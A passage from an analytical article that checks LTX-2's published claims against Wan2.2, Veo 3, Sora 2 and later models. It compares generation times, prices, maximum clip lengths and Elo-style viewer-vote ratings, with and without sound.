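| LTX-2, one stage, 40 steps with three passes each | 120 | 146 s |
| LTX-2, two stages, 40 small steps and 3 large | 120 small, 3 large | 32 s |
| Wan2.2 Lightning, 4 steps | 4 | 46 s |
| LTX-2 distilled, one stage, 8 steps | 8 | 10 s |
| LTX-2 distilled, two stages, 8 small steps and 3 large | 8 small, 3 large | 6 s |

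The distilled version of LTX-2 is about 5 times faster than the distilled version of Wan2.2 in one stage and 8 times faster in two stages. This advantage is still large, but smaller than in the H100 test.

Which model in this table is faster depends on which versions are compared. The two-stage distilled LTX-2 is about 160 times faster than the full Wan2.2-A14B, but Wan2.2 Lightning is about 3 times faster than the full one-stage LTX-2. A user might see either difference, but neither is much evidence of which design is more efficient.

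Distillation can go further than the version Lightricks released. At 512 × 768, the four-step model from Yang and colleagues reduced the time from 50.52 seconds to 2.51, a 20-fold gain. Using fewer steps accounts for a factor of 10, and dropping guidance apparently accounts for the other factor of 2. They then changed how the network runs, mainly by using 8-bit arithmetic and having each token attend to only about 30% of the others. At 1024 × 1792, these changes reduced the time from 16.50 seconds to 5.83. Many of these methods would also work on Wan2.2, so the speed of a very fast LTX-2 demonstration may be due as much to later optimisation as to the original model.

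### Text encoding and decoding

When the video model needs only a few seconds, the other steps take up a significant share of the total time. Gemma 3 has to process the prompt before the video model can start. On a consumer card, the two models may not both fit in memory, so the software has to reload Gemma whenever the prompt changes. Lightricks offers a free online service that processes the prompt instead, in under a second.

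In a small model, decoding can take longer than the steps themselves. In *FastFrames* (2026), a 1.3-billion-parameter video model running on an H100 at 720p took 101 milliseconds for one pass and 408 to decode with an ordinary VAE. With four passes, decoding would take half the total time. The developers built a replacement decoder that takes 3 milliseconds. LTX-2's network is ten times larger, so decoding should be a smaller part of its total. Still, one RTX 5090 owner wrote on Lightricks' discussion page for LTX-2.5 that everything before decoding took a minute and a half and decoding took another minute and a half. That user was also having trouble with the decoder's settings, so the case may not be typical.

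Fixed delays like these reduce the speed ratio between two fast models. If text encoding and decoding took five seconds for each of the distilled versions, Wan2.2 Lightning would take 51 seconds and the two-stage LTX-2 about 11, reducing LTX-2's advantage from 8-fold to less than 5-fold. Five seconds would make much less difference for the full models.

A clip can take much longer to generate than its steps alone. *Difflet* (2026), from the computing company Yotta Labs, reports that a small 49-frame LTX-2 clip with 20 steps took about 27 seconds on Amazon's Trainium chips. The steps would take less than 9 of those seconds at the 0.44 seconds per step measured on Trainium2. For Wan2.1, the steps account for about 11 of 13 seconds. Yotta Labs does not break down the remaining 18 seconds or so for LTX-2, which could include extra guidance passes as well as the decoding of picture and sound.

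### Timings on named hardware

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from two separate sources that both used an RTX 5090. NVIDIA's *Quick Start Guide For LTX-2 In ComfyUI* gives about 25 seconds for a four-second LTX-2 clip at 720p. AC4K reports 1,240 seconds for a five-second clip from Wan2.2-A14B. Per second of video, LTX-2 was about 40 times faster.

The settings probably explain much of that gap. Twenty guided steps at full size would take LTX-2 more than 25 seconds even on an H100, so Nvidia was probably using two stages or the distilled version. Wan2.2 ran all 40 of its steps. The comparison fairly represents what the card's owners would experience if they followed each set of instructions, but it can't confirm the 18-fold figure.

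A video also takes much longer to make when the job doesn't fit in the graphics card's memory. According to Nvidia, doubling the LTX-2 clip to eight seconds raises the time from 25 seconds to three minutes, because the job exceeds the card's 32 GB and the software has to keep moving parts of it to and from the computer's main memory. The extra computation alone would raise the time to only about one minute. Wan2.2-A14B runs short of memory on even shorter clips. DFloat11, which publishes a losslessly compressed copy of the model, reports that the 16-bit original ran out of memory on an A100, an older data-centre chip. The compressed version took 42 minutes to make five seconds of video at 720p.

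Yotta Labs timed single steps of both models on an H100 and measured 0.55 seconds for Wan2.2-A14B and 0.31 for LTX-2. That makes LTX-2 less than twice as fast, a very different ratio from Lightricks' figure. But the clips were probably very different. For finished videos, Yotta Labs lists 9 frames at 832 × 480 for Wan2.1, which has the same architecture for this purpose, and 49 frames at 704 × 480 for LTX-2. If the step test used those sizes, LTX-2 was generating more than five times as many frames and was about 8 times faster per pixel, which is what the formula predicts for clips so small that attention hardly matters. The result therefore seems to support Lightricks' account of where the speed comes from.

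Yang and colleagues give the most detailed timings of LTX-2. The 19-billion-parameter model they started from took 318.74 seconds to generate 121 frames at 1024 × 1792 in 40 steps. This time excludes decoding, combining picture with sound, and saving the file.

They say they used a single H20, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, but the times look too fast for that chip. One pass at this size needs about 1,450 trillion operations. Their four-step model ran in 16.50 seconds before further optimisation, so the hardware must have performed about 350 trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion per second for 16-bit numbers. Perhaps several chips shared the work, or the team used a faster one. The ratios between their timings should still be sound if they used the same hardware throughout, but 318.74 seconds is not a good guide to how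 long an H20 would take.

The same team timed Ovi, the open model that HaCohen and colleagues said was slower than LTX-2 without giving numbers. Ovi took 76.79 seconds, about 1.5 times as long as the 50.52 seconds for the full LTX-2 at 512 × 768.

### Waiting times for hosted models

Nobody outside Google and OpenAI has been able to count the steps or passes that Veo 3 and Sora 2 use, so customers can only measure how long each service takes to return a clip. SiliconANGLE compared the launch claim that the hosted LTX-2 makes a six-second clip in five seconds with a standard time of one to two minutes for Sora 2. By those figures, Sora 2 takes 12 to 24 times as long, but the comparison uses Lightricks' best case and OpenAI's ordinary one.

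A time of five seconds is believable if Lightricks used a distilled model and several chips. By the same arithmetic, the two-stage distilled version would need about 7 seconds to run the network on one H100 for six seconds of video at 720p, and about 21 seconds at 1080p. Dividing the work among several chips would shorten both times.

Using more chips would not reduce the computation, though. Baseten, a company that hosts AI models, explains that a server commonly uses all eight of its chips on one video at a time. A clip that takes 10 seconds on eight chips uses as much chip time as one that takes 80 seconds on a single chip. A customer who sees only the 10 seconds can't tell whether the model is efficient or the company is running it on many chips. Queues add to the uncertainty, since customers of a popular service may have to wait before it starts work on their clips.

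The testing company Artificial Analysis tries to make waiting times comparable by requesting the same clip from each service. Its *LTX-2 Pro Quality, Generation Time & Price Analysis* lists the standard request as five seconds at 720p and 24 frames per second. When a service doesn't offer those settings, the company uses the closest available ones and labels them.

Even the closest available settings differ substantially between these models. LTX-2 Pro makes six seconds of video at 1080p, while Sora 2 makes four seconds. If Sora 2's other settings are the standard ones, LTX-2 Pro has to produce about 3.4 times as many pixels, which puts it at a disadvantage. The Wan2.2 entry is the Lightning version, hosted by Prodia, which has an advantage because it is distilled and, at 16 frames per second, generates only two-thirds as many frames. Artificial Analysis discloses these differences, and its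 times are useful for choosing a service, but they are a poor way to compare the underlying models.

### Prices and the "fraction" of the cost

In June 2026, a minute of video cost $2.40 with LTX-2 Fast, $6.00 with Sora 2 and $24.00 with Veo 3.1, according to Artificial Analysis.

However, Fast is the cheapest version of LTX-2. GamesBeat reported launch prices starting at $0.08 per second ($4.80 per minute) for Pro and $0.16 per second ($9.60 per minute) for Ultra, somewhat higher than AI News gave. At those prices, Pro would be only a little cheaper than Sora 2, and Ultra would cost more, though it was meant for 4K video.

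HaCohen and colleagues say that LTX-2 delivers results comparable to closed models "at a fraction of their computational cost and inference time". Supporting this claim would require price, speed and quality results from the same version of LTX-2. They don't identify the version that viewers judged in their internal study. If it was the full model, which makes three passes per step, the speed and price of Fast may not apply to it.

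Even a fair price comparison would be a poor measure of computation. A price includes the company's profit or loss, and a new service may run at a loss to attract customers. The cost of running the same model can also vary widely. Baseten says that its software, on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, reduced the cost of running Wan2.2 by 67% for large customers. A price ratio of 2.5 between different models from different companies is therefore weak evidence of a difference in computation.

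Lightricks still has a reasonable case. LTX-2 compresses video very heavily, and a rival with compression closer to Wan2.2's would need many times as much computation for the same clip. But Google and OpenAI serve far more customers and also have strong reasons to compress and distil their models. The claim about time has some support, at least for the hosted Fast version against Sora 2, but the claim about computation is a guess, though possibly a good one.

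### LTX-2.5

Lightricks has since published timings for LTX-2.5 and several closed models, which appear in a guide to running LTX-2.5 by Runpod, a company that rents out graphics chips. The task was to turn an image into a ten-second clip at 24 frames per second. LTX-2.5 took 6.8 seconds on two warmed-up Nvidia GB200 processors and 23.7 seconds through Lightricks' own online service.

| Model | Time reported |
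|---|---|
| LTX-2.5 on two GB200s | 6.8 s |
| LTX-2.5 online, at 1080p | 23.7 s |
| Gemini Omni Flash online | 52 s |
| Grok 1.5 online | 63 s |
| Veo 3.1 online, eight-second clip | 70 s |
| MiniMax H3 online | 180 s |
| Seedance 2.5 online | 317 s |
| Kling 3.0 Pro online | 398 s |

Runpod concludes from these figures that LTX-2.5 is about 7.6 times faster than the nearest closed model and 58 times faster than the slowest. Both ratios compare the wait for other companies' online services with LTX-2.5's 6.8 seconds, which requires two very expensive processors and no queue. When all the models run as online services, LTX-2.5 is about 2.2 times faster than Gemini Omni Flash, 3 times faster than Veo 3.1 (3.7 times per second of video) and 17 times faster than Kling 3.0 Pro. Runpod cautions that Lightricks ran these tests itself. The settings also differed between services. The LTX service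 doesn't offer 720p, so it had to make a larger video than most of the others, which put it at a disadvantage.

A run by another hosting company, Segmind, suggests that the claimed online speed is accurate. In its *LTX 2.5 Pro and Fast Guide*, LTX 2.5 Fast made a 20-second 720p clip with sound in 37.3 seconds. Segmind charged $2.25 for the clip, or $6.75 per minute of video, which is nearly three times the price of LTX-2 Fast and slightly more than OpenAI charged for Sora 2.

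Segmind found that this clip took less time to generate than a six-second one at 4K, and concludes that generation time depends much more on resolution than on duration. But both matter. At the same frame rate, the 4K clip has 9 times as many pixels per frame and 30% as many frames, so it has about 2.7 times as many pixels in total.

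## How long a clip each model can make

When Lightricks published its technical report in January 2026, LTX-2 could generate clips of up to 20 seconds, longer than Veo 3 could make and longer than developers could get from Sora 2. But subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive plan, had been able to make 25-second videos on the Sora website since October 2025.

The "maximum length" of a clip can mean several things. Single-pass length is the longest clip a model can make in one generation. A product limit is the longest clip a service lets customers request. A company may set this limit below the single-pass length to save computation, or above it by joining clips on the server. Extended length is how long a clip customers can make by repeatedly continuing an earlier one. Coherent length is how long a clip keeps its faces and setting consistent and its sound in sync with the picture.

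HaCohen and colleagues describe LTX-2's 20 seconds as "continuous video", which suggests they meant the length generated in a single pass. They write that it exceeds the limits of Veo 3 (12 seconds), Sora 2 (16 seconds), and Ovi and Wan 2.5 (10 seconds each). They give no source for these figures, and the ones for Veo 3 and Sora 2 don't match what Google and OpenAI offered at the time.

### Where the 12 and the 16 come from

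Google's *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API* lists lengths of 4, 6 and 8 seconds for both Veo 3 and Veo 3.1, with only 8 seconds available at 1080p. However, another table on the same page lists 8 seconds as the only length for Veo 3. Google's technical report on Veo 3, *Veo*, which HaCohen and colleagues cite in other parts of their paper, does not give a clip length.

This error favours Google. With the correct figure, LTX-2's longest clip is 2.5 times as long as Veo 3's, instead of 1.7 times.

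Neowin's *OpenAI makes Sora 2 models available to developers via API* reported a 12-second limit for Sora 2 when OpenAI opened the model's API, which lets developers' programs request clips. Perhaps the LTX-2 team attributed this limit to the wrong model. The 16-second figure is harder to explain. It is close to the 15 seconds that the Sora app allowed, and OpenAI did add a 16-second setting, but only two months after the technical report came out.

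### How Sora 2's limit changed

OpenAI raised Sora 2's clip-length limits several times in the year the model was available. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the dates of the API changes, and eWeek's *Sora 2 Update* (2025) covers the early limits in the app and on the website.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The app launches, with clips of up to 10 seconds |
| 6 October 2025 | The API opens, with clips of up to 12 seconds |
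| Mid-October 2025 | The app and website allow 15 seconds for everyone, and the website allows 25 for Pro subscribers |
| 12 March 2026 | The API limit rises to 20 seconds, and developers can extend clips |
| 26 April 2026 | The app and website close |
| 24 September 2026 | The API closes |

The Sora 2 API was still limited to 12-second clips when the technical report came out. In *Sora-2-pro longer videos not working?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found that the API accepted only 4, 8 or 12 seconds, even for Sora 2 Pro. The user also complained that clips ended abruptly, in one case halfway through a sentence.

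The March increase seems to have reached developers unevenly. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora* lists 16- and 20-second clips for both Sora 2 and Sora 2 Pro. But in another forum thread, *Sora-2 API not allowing durations of 15 or 20 seconds*, developers reported that the official software still accepted only the old lengths for new clips. Once the new lengths worked, LTX-2 no longer had an advantage in clip length over the Sora 2 API, which by then also offered 1080p through Sora 2 Pro.

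It is unclear whether Sora 2 made its 25-second videos in a single generation. On the day OpenAI announced them, it also gave Pro subscribers Storyboard, which TechRadar's *OpenAI just gave Sora 2 two big upgrades* describes as a way to piece clips together, so the longest videos may have consisted of several clips. But eWeek reported that users chose the length in the website's ordinary settings.

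OpenAI's usage limits are also weak evidence that Sora 2 generates a long video in a single pass rather than joining shorter clips. According to eWeek, a 15-second video counted as two videos towards a user's daily limit and a 25-second video counted as four. If a 10-second video counted as one, a 25-second video used four times the allowance for 2.5 times the length. Making separate clips and joining them should take only about 2.5 times as much compute, whereas the compute needed for a single pass rises faster than the video's length. However, OpenAI may simply have wanted to discourage long videos.

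The question may never have a firm answer because Sora 2 was a closed model. It matters for comparing the technology, but it hardly matters to a customer who asked for a 25-second clip and got one. The claim that LTX-2 made longer clips than Sora 2 was true of the products people could use in January 2026, except for Pro subscribers.

According to OpenAI's *Sora is here*, the first Sora could already generate 20-second videos in December 2024, though without sound.

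### Which LTX-2 makes 20 seconds

On Lightricks' own service, only one setting of one version reached 20 seconds. LTX's *Supported Models* gives these limits for the hosted LTX-2:

| Version | Resolution | Frames per second | Longest clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1080p | 25 | 20 s |
| Fast | 1080p | 50 | 10 s |
| Fast | 1440p or 4K | 25 or 50 | 10 s |
| Pro | 1080p, 1440p or 4K | 25 or 50 | 10 s |

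Customers therefore could not get the combination GamesBeat described, a 20-second clip in 4K at 50 frames per second. Choosing either 4K or 50 frames per second limited the clip to 10 seconds.

The limit on Pro is more important because Lightricks recommended Fast for drafts and Pro for everyday professional work. A customer who followed that advice could make a 20-second draft but only a 10-second finished clip. Ten seconds is longer than Veo 3's 8, but shorter than the 12 that the Sora 2 API offered and the 15 available to everyone in the Sora app. HaCohen and colleagues don't mention that the 20-second limit depends on the version.

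Lightricks may have limited Pro for commercial reasons, since a later Pro model could make longer clips. LTX's *API Changelog* says that LTX-2.3 Pro can generate video to accompany a soundtrack of up to 20 seconds at 720p or 1080p, or up to 10 seconds at 1440p and 4K.

LTX-2 did not make the longest clips in Lightricks' own video app. Lightricks' *What's the maximum video length in Gen Space?* lists a maximum of 30 seconds per clip for the older LTXV models and 20 for LTX-2 Fast, which it calls "a close second". The older models were silent, so this doesn't contradict the claim about video with sound, but it does show that Lightricks had accepted a shorter limit in its newer model, at least temporarily.

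People who download the weights don't face a product limit, but many will never reach 20 seconds because their computers don't have enough memory. For a first attempt on a home computer, NVIDIA recommends a 4-second clip on a graphics card with at least 16 GB of memory, or a 3-second clip on one with at least 12 GB. It also suggests lowering the frame rate to 15 per second if little is moving, so that the same number of frames lasts longer.

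### Why long clips are expensive

Because of attention, computation grows faster than clip length. The formula used for the H100 test gives a rough estimate of this growth. For LTX-2 at 720p and 24 frames per second, going from 5 seconds to 20 multiplies the computation for one pass by about 7. The same change multiplies it by nearly 13 for Wan2.2-A14B, which starts with far more tokens.

LTX-2's heavy compression helps most with long clips. At 720p, LTX-2 uses about 54,000 tokens for a 20-second clip, while Wan2.2-A14B uses about 76,000 for its usual five seconds at 16 frames per second. One pass over the LTX-2 clip takes a little more than half the computation of one pass over the Wan2.2 clip.

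Alibaba intended Wan2.2 to make five-second clips, a quarter of LTX-2's 20-second limit. HaCohen and colleagues compare LTX-2 with Wan2.2 on speed, but on length they compare it with Wan 2.5, a newer model with a 10-second limit. This makes LTX-2's lead look smaller, but it is the fairer comparison because Wan 2.5 was the more recent competitor. Users can ask Wan2.2 for more frames than Alibaba intended, but generating them would take much more time and memory, and the extra seconds might not look right.

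LTX-2 relies on more than compression to reach 20 seconds at 1080p. In the published procedure, the model generates the whole clip at once only at a small base size, where one pass over 20 seconds takes roughly three times as much computation as the step in the H100 test. It then refines the clip in overlapping tiles, each covering part of the frame for part of the clip's duration.

LTX-2 generates the composition, movement and sound timing of a 20-second clip in a single pass, but not the fine detail. The texture of a coat two seconds in may come from a different tile than its texture at 18 seconds. The overlaps and blending should hide the joins between neighbouring tiles, but tiles far apart in time share only the low-resolution version of the clip. This is a reasonable compromise, since viewers are more likely to notice a person changing shape than a slightly different weave in a coat.

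### Extending a clip

Customers who need more than one pass can provide can ask some services to continue a clip. Veo 3.1 adds 7 seconds at a time, up to 20 times. Starting from an 8-second clip, that gives

8 + (20 × 7) = 148 seconds

Google allows extension only at 720p. The new segment continues from the last second (24 frames) of the old one. Those frames are enough to show how things are moving, and using only one second keeps the computation for each extension about the same however long the video has become.

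The drawback is that the model can't use earlier parts of the video. Google warns that a voice can't be extended effectively unless it is present in the last second. If a character stops talking two seconds before the join, the model has no example of the voice for the next segment. The same presumably applies to a face that has turned away from the camera or a room the camera has left, except for what the user can describe in the prompt.

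Sora 2 instead let developers extend an existing clip. From March 2026, they could do this up to six times, adding up to 20 seconds each time, to a maximum of 120 seconds including the original clip. According to OpenAI, the model used the whole earlier clip as context, which should help keep a voice or a room consistent. Each extension would also need more computation than the last if the model attended to every earlier frame, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it handled the context. Customers could upload a character, such as a mascot, to keep its appearance consistent, but extensions couldn't use these saved characters, so the model had to take the character's appearance from the clip itself.

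Lightricks offers an extension function for LTX-2.3 Pro but not for LTX-2.3 Fast. HaCohen and colleagues give no extended length for LTX-2. Because the model can start from a still image, anyone with the weights can use the last frame of one clip as the first frame of the next. But a single frame doesn't show how things are moving, so a moving car may slow down or change direction at the join. Wan2.2's image-to-video model can be used in the same way and has the same problem. Clips from any of these models can be extended until the result is no longer worth watching or a company stops accepting requests.

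With extensions, Veo 3.1 can make a clip of 148 seconds, more than seven times LTX-2's 20. The LTX-2 technical report instead compares LTX-2 with Veo 3, for which Google lists no extension function. That comparison is accurate, but Veo 3.1 had been available for about three months when the report came out, and a reader choosing between current products would have wanted to know about it.

LTX-2 still has a practical advantage for clips of around 20 seconds. With Veo 3.1, a customer has to generate 8 seconds and extend the clip twice, which gives 22 seconds at 720p with two joins. LTX-2 Fast makes 20 seconds at 1080p from one request, and it can generate the beginning and end of the scene together, so early events can still influence the last few seconds.

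### Drift

HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that beyond roughly 20 seconds LTX-2 can suffer from "temporal drift, degraded synchronization, or reduced scene diversity". Drift means that things that should stay the same, such as a face, a jacket or the layout of a room, gradually change. With poor synchronisation, lips and speech no longer match. Reduced scene diversity presumably means that the model fills the extra time by repeating the scene or barely changing it.

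This admission makes the 20-second figure more credible in one way, because the team apparently based the limit on quality rather than on the longest clip that would fit in memory. But they publish no measurements of coherence at different lengths, such as how often viewers noticed a changed face after 5, 10 and 20 seconds. Drift probably doesn't begin suddenly at 20 seconds, so some clips of 15 or 18 seconds are likely to show it too, particularly if they contain a lot of movement or several speakers.

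A blind test could show whether a clip made in a single long pass is more coherent than one joined from several segments. Each model would get the same prompts at several lengths, and viewers would judge only the last few seconds of each clip, without knowing its model or length. Veo 3.1 would need extensions to make the 20-second clips. A single pass seems likely to be more coherent given how attention works, but a larger or better-trained model could still produce more coherent clips from joined segments.

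A model's maximum clip length doesn't show how long it can sustain a single shot, because a clip can contain several. Google observed that Veo 3 has a bias towards cinematic footage with frequent cuts, so even an 8-second clip may not contain 8 seconds of uninterrupted action. Viewers don't expect movement to continue smoothly across a cut, which makes the model's task easier, but the model also has to keep the same person recognisable from a new angle. Generating 20 seconds of one person walking through a house is therefore a different achievement from generating four short shots that total 20 seconds.

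Twenty seconds is enough for a short advertisement or one scene of dialogue, but anything longer requires joining clips, whichever model someone uses. HaCohen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the longer limit makes LTX-2 "uniquely suited for long-form creative content and complex narrative generation". They acknowledge in their own list of limitations that narrative coherence depends on external systems, such as a language model that writes the prompts.

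### Clip length in late 2026

Lightricks has not raised the limit since. LTX-2.5 Fast makes clips of up to 20 seconds at 720p or 1080p and 24 or 25 frames per second, and LTX-2.5 Pro is still limited to 10 seconds. The company has instead worked on consistency, and says that characters, lighting and voices now stay the same between shots in the same clip.

Users can also let LTX-2.5 choose the length from the prompt, with a short clip for a simple action and a longer one for a sequence of shots. This may help with the kind of abrupt ending the Sora user complained about. LTX-2.5 has no extension function, so customers who want one have to use LTX-2.3 Pro. LTX lists the removal of the original LTX-2, the model in the technical report, from its API under 16 August 2026. That leaves the downloadable weights as the main way to get a 20-second clip from that model.

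Another video model, MAGI-2, makes 30-second clips. Google's Veo 3.1 generates at most 8 seconds at a time, the same as Veo 3, and customers who want a longer video have to add 7-second extensions.

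## Quality judged by viewers' votes

LTX-2 compares much better with Veo 3 and Sora 2 in viewers' votes when the clips are silent. In November 2025, people who watched silent clips liked the hosted LTX-2 Pro about as much as Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro. In June 2026, ratings of clips with sound implied that viewers would choose LTX-2 Pro over Veo 3.1 only about a quarter of the time. The downloadable version of LTX-2 has done worse against Wan2.2-A14B than the hosted versions have.

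### How votes become ratings

Most of the evidence comes from arenas, which are websites that collect votes on pairs of clips. Two models get the same prompt, and a viewer watches both results and picks one. Viewers aren't told which model made which clip, so they can't favour a famous company.

Counting wins alone would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arenas therefore fit all the votes at once, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each video model a strength s and assumes that, when model A meets model B, the share of viewers who prefer A is

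s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. An Elo rating, a scale borrowed from chess, is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. Written in terms of ratings, the share of votes that the lower-rated model should get is

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

| Gap in rating | Expected share for the lower-rated model |
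|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 47% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 190 | 25% |
| 400 | 9% |

A model's share of the votes is an average over whatever prompts the arena used, so it can't show that a model is good at landscapes but bad at dialogue.

The constant is arbitrary, so a rating can only be interpreted relative to others on the same leaderboard. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* fixed ByteDance's Seedance 1.5 Pro at 1000 and rated Kling 3.0 Pro at 1093. According to Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, the company now fixes Kling 3.0 Pro at 1000 instead, so Kling's rating dropped 93 points with no decline in its quality.

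The two boards would not be comparable even with the 93 points added back, because the prompts and rival models can change too. Between the June board and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* from November, LTX-2.3 Pro fell 73 points, from 958 to 885, while LTX-2.3 Fast fell 140, from 976 to 836, which put Pro ahead of Fast. Subtracting one rating from another therefore makes sense only within a single board on a single date. The gap between two models on the same board is safer to compare across boards, since it translates into a share of votes, but the voters and prompts may still differ.

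### The evidence at launch

HaCohen and colleagues based their claim about sound and picture together on an internal study. Participants judged clips on visual realism, sound quality and timing, such as whether lips matched speech. HaCohen and colleagues report only that LTX-2's preference scores are "comparable to leading proprietary models, including Veo 3 and Sora 2". They don't give the scores, the number of participants, the prompts or the clip settings.

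If the number of votes is unknown, "comparable" could include quite a large difference. With 100 votes, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a model that viewers actually prefer 43% of the time could easily look tied. Several thousand votes would be enough to show clearly that viewers preferred the other model.

The team's other evidence at least came from outside the company. LTX-2 ranked third for image-to-video and fourth for text-to-video at Artificial Analysis on 6 November 2025. Lightricks had announced the same positions a day earlier in *Artificial Analysis Ranks LTX-2 Among Top AI Video Models* (2025). It called the results preliminary, warned that they could change as more votes came in, and said that voters had judged the video without sound. The technical report omits the word "preliminary" but puts the rankings under a heading about video-only tests.

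Aigazine, a news site, published the text-to-video ratings from around that time:

| Model, without sound | Rating | Matchups |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 Turbo 1080p | 1232 | 6,610 |
| Veo 3 | 1228 | 9,371 |
| Veo 3.1 Preview | 1216 | 3,151 |
| LTX-2 Pro | 1216 | 1,944 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1212 | 5,557 |

These gaps are very small. A viewer would be expected to choose LTX-2 Pro over Veo 3 about 48% of the time, and over Sora 2 Pro about 51%. LTX-2 Pro's rating, based on 1,944 matchups, has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, too wide to separate it from any of the other four. HaCohen and colleagues write that LTX-2 "surpassed" Sora 2 Pro, but "tied with" would have been more accurate because its 4-point lead is within that margin.

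Lightricks also said in the announcement that it had engaged Artificial Analysis for ongoing benchmarking before launches. This doesn't discredit the ranking, since voters still didn't know whose clips they were watching. However, a developer that can test several candidates privately may release the one that an arena's voters happen to like best, which would inflate its ranking there. Lightricks doesn't say whether it tested LTX-2 this way. Testing before release is common, and Arena, the other large voting site, tells visitors they may encounter unreleased models under code names.

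### Later votes without sound

Before LTX-2, Wan2.2-A14B was the best-rated open model. The Decoder's *Wan2.2 A14B now leads the rankings for open source video models* reported that it ranked seventh overall for text-to-video at Artificial Analysis but only fourteenth for image-to-video. The article suggests that the model's frame rate, 16 frames per second against 24 for some competitors, probably lowered its ranking.

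By January 2026 LTX-2 had overtaken Wan2.2. Mordi, writing for Aigazine, gives ratings of 1198 for LTX-2 Pro, 1195 for LTX-2 Fast and 1130 for Wan2.2-A14B, and says that LTX-2 also won on image-to-video. LTX-2 Pro's 68-point lead is clear, and means that about 60% of viewers would choose it over Wan2.2, an older model without sound.

Mordi adds that the downloadable versions of LTX-2 differ from Pro and Fast, which include further improvements to how the service generates clips. Artificial Analysis still marks Pro and Fast as "Open Weights" on its boards, with a link to the download. Readers could easily mistake a rating of Lightricks' paid service for one of the files they can run at home.

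LTX-2 Pro's rating without sound on Artificial Analysis fell from 1216 in November to about 1133 in March, and was 1134 in June. The drop may only reflect a shift in the scale as stronger models joined and the company changed who could vote. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, its silent image-to-video ratings include public votes only up to the end of 2025, and all later votes come from evaluators the company has vetted. If the text-to-video board followed the same rule, the public cast the votes behind LTX-2's launch rankings, and vetted evaluators cast most of the later ones.

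A model's rank on the board is more informative than its score. In June 2026, LTX-2 Pro still ranked first among open models without sound, just ahead of LTX-2 Fast at 1130 and the newer LTX-2.3 Fast at 1125. The best closed models had moved well ahead, led by HappyHorse-1.0, from an Alibaba team, at 1357.

### Votes with sound

Lightricks designed LTX-2 to generate picture and sound together, so votes on clips with sound are the proper test of its claim. They are also where LTX-2 does worst. The June 2026 board lists 23 models, each with a margin of error of about 10 points:

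| Model, with sound | Rating | Expected share for LTX-2 Pro | Expected share for LTX-2 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 1094 | 25% | 28% |
| Sora 2 (December version) | 1080 | 27% | 30% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1072 | 28% | 31% |
| Wan 2.6 | 1029 | 33% | 36% |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 976 | 40% | 43% |
| LTX-2 Fast | 929 | 46% | – |
| LTX-2 Pro | 904 | – | 54% |

The first row works out as follows. Veo 3.1 is 1094 − 904 = 190 points ahead of LTX-2 Pro, and

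1 / (1 + 10^(190/400)) = 1 / (1 + 2.99) ≈ 0.25

If 100 viewers compared a clip from each model, about 25 would prefer LTX-2 Pro's. The margins of error change this by only a point or two. LTX-2 Pro ranked second from last, ahead of Agnes-Video-V2.0.

LTX-2 Fast also beat LTX-2 Pro, although Lightricks charged more for Pro and recommended Fast for drafts. Fast led again when the input was a still image, scoring 929 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* in August 2026, while Pro scored 871 and ranked last of 31 models. That gap means about 58% of viewers would choose Fast over Pro.

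Sound doesn't explain all of LTX-2 Pro's deficit, because by June it also trailed the best models on silent clips. Artificial Analysis published ratings both with and without sound for five of the same rivals, so readers can compare LTX-2 Pro's gap to each of them under both conditions.

| Rival | Lead over LTX-2 Pro without sound | Lead over LTX-2 Pro with sound |
|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 Omni 1080p (Pro) | 98 | 195 |
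| grok-imagine-video | 99 | 174 |
| Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro) | 116 | 189 |
| Seedance 2.0 720p | 139 | 307 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 223 | 307 |

All five rivals' leads over LTX-2 Pro grow when viewers can hear the clips, by between 73 and 168 points. Against grok-imagine-video, for example, LTX-2 Pro's expected share of votes falls from 36% to 27%. Sound may not explain the whole difference, because the two boards may have had different mixes of voters and prompts. But the change is large and consistent. LTX-2's picture ranked near the middle for its time, and its sound seems to have lowered its rating.

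Loudness is unlikely to be the reason. Under rules it had published by December 2026, Artificial Analysis adjusts every clip to about the same volume. It also asks evaluators to wear headphones and doesn't accept a vote until both clips have played for at least 8 seconds. About one matchup in five is a check with an obvious answer, and the company discards all the votes from a session that fails these checks. If similar rules applied in June, the voters were paying attention.

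### The downloadable model

Arena, formerly LMArena, runs a separate leaderboard. Unlike Artificial Analysis, it has tested a model listed as "LTX-2 19B", the name of the downloadable version. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026) reproduces Arena's rankings from February 2026. For text-to-video, LTX-2 19B scored 1110 ± 12 and Wan2.2-A14B scored 1130 ± 15. The ranges overlap, so the two were roughly tied, with LTX-2 slightly behind.

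With a still image as input, LTX-2 19B was clearly behind Wan2.2-A14B, with a rating of 1114 ± 8 against 1167 ± 9. At those ratings, about 58% of viewers would choose Wan2.2. The image-to-video board that Arena (2026) published on 10 February has the same ratings and vote counts, which suggests that OpenEnvision Lab copied the rest of the figures correctly too.

Arena's own text-to-video boards from 6 March 2026 and 12 May 2026 show LTX-2 catching up:

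| Text-to-video board | LTX-2 19B | Votes | Wan2.2-A14B | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1110 ± 12 | 13,698 | 1130 ± 15 | 11,159 |
| 6 March 2026 | 1122 ± 10 | 21,120 | 1130 ± 15 | 11,158 |
| 12 May 2026 | 1135 ± 9 | 42,742 | 1133 ± 15 | 10,419 |

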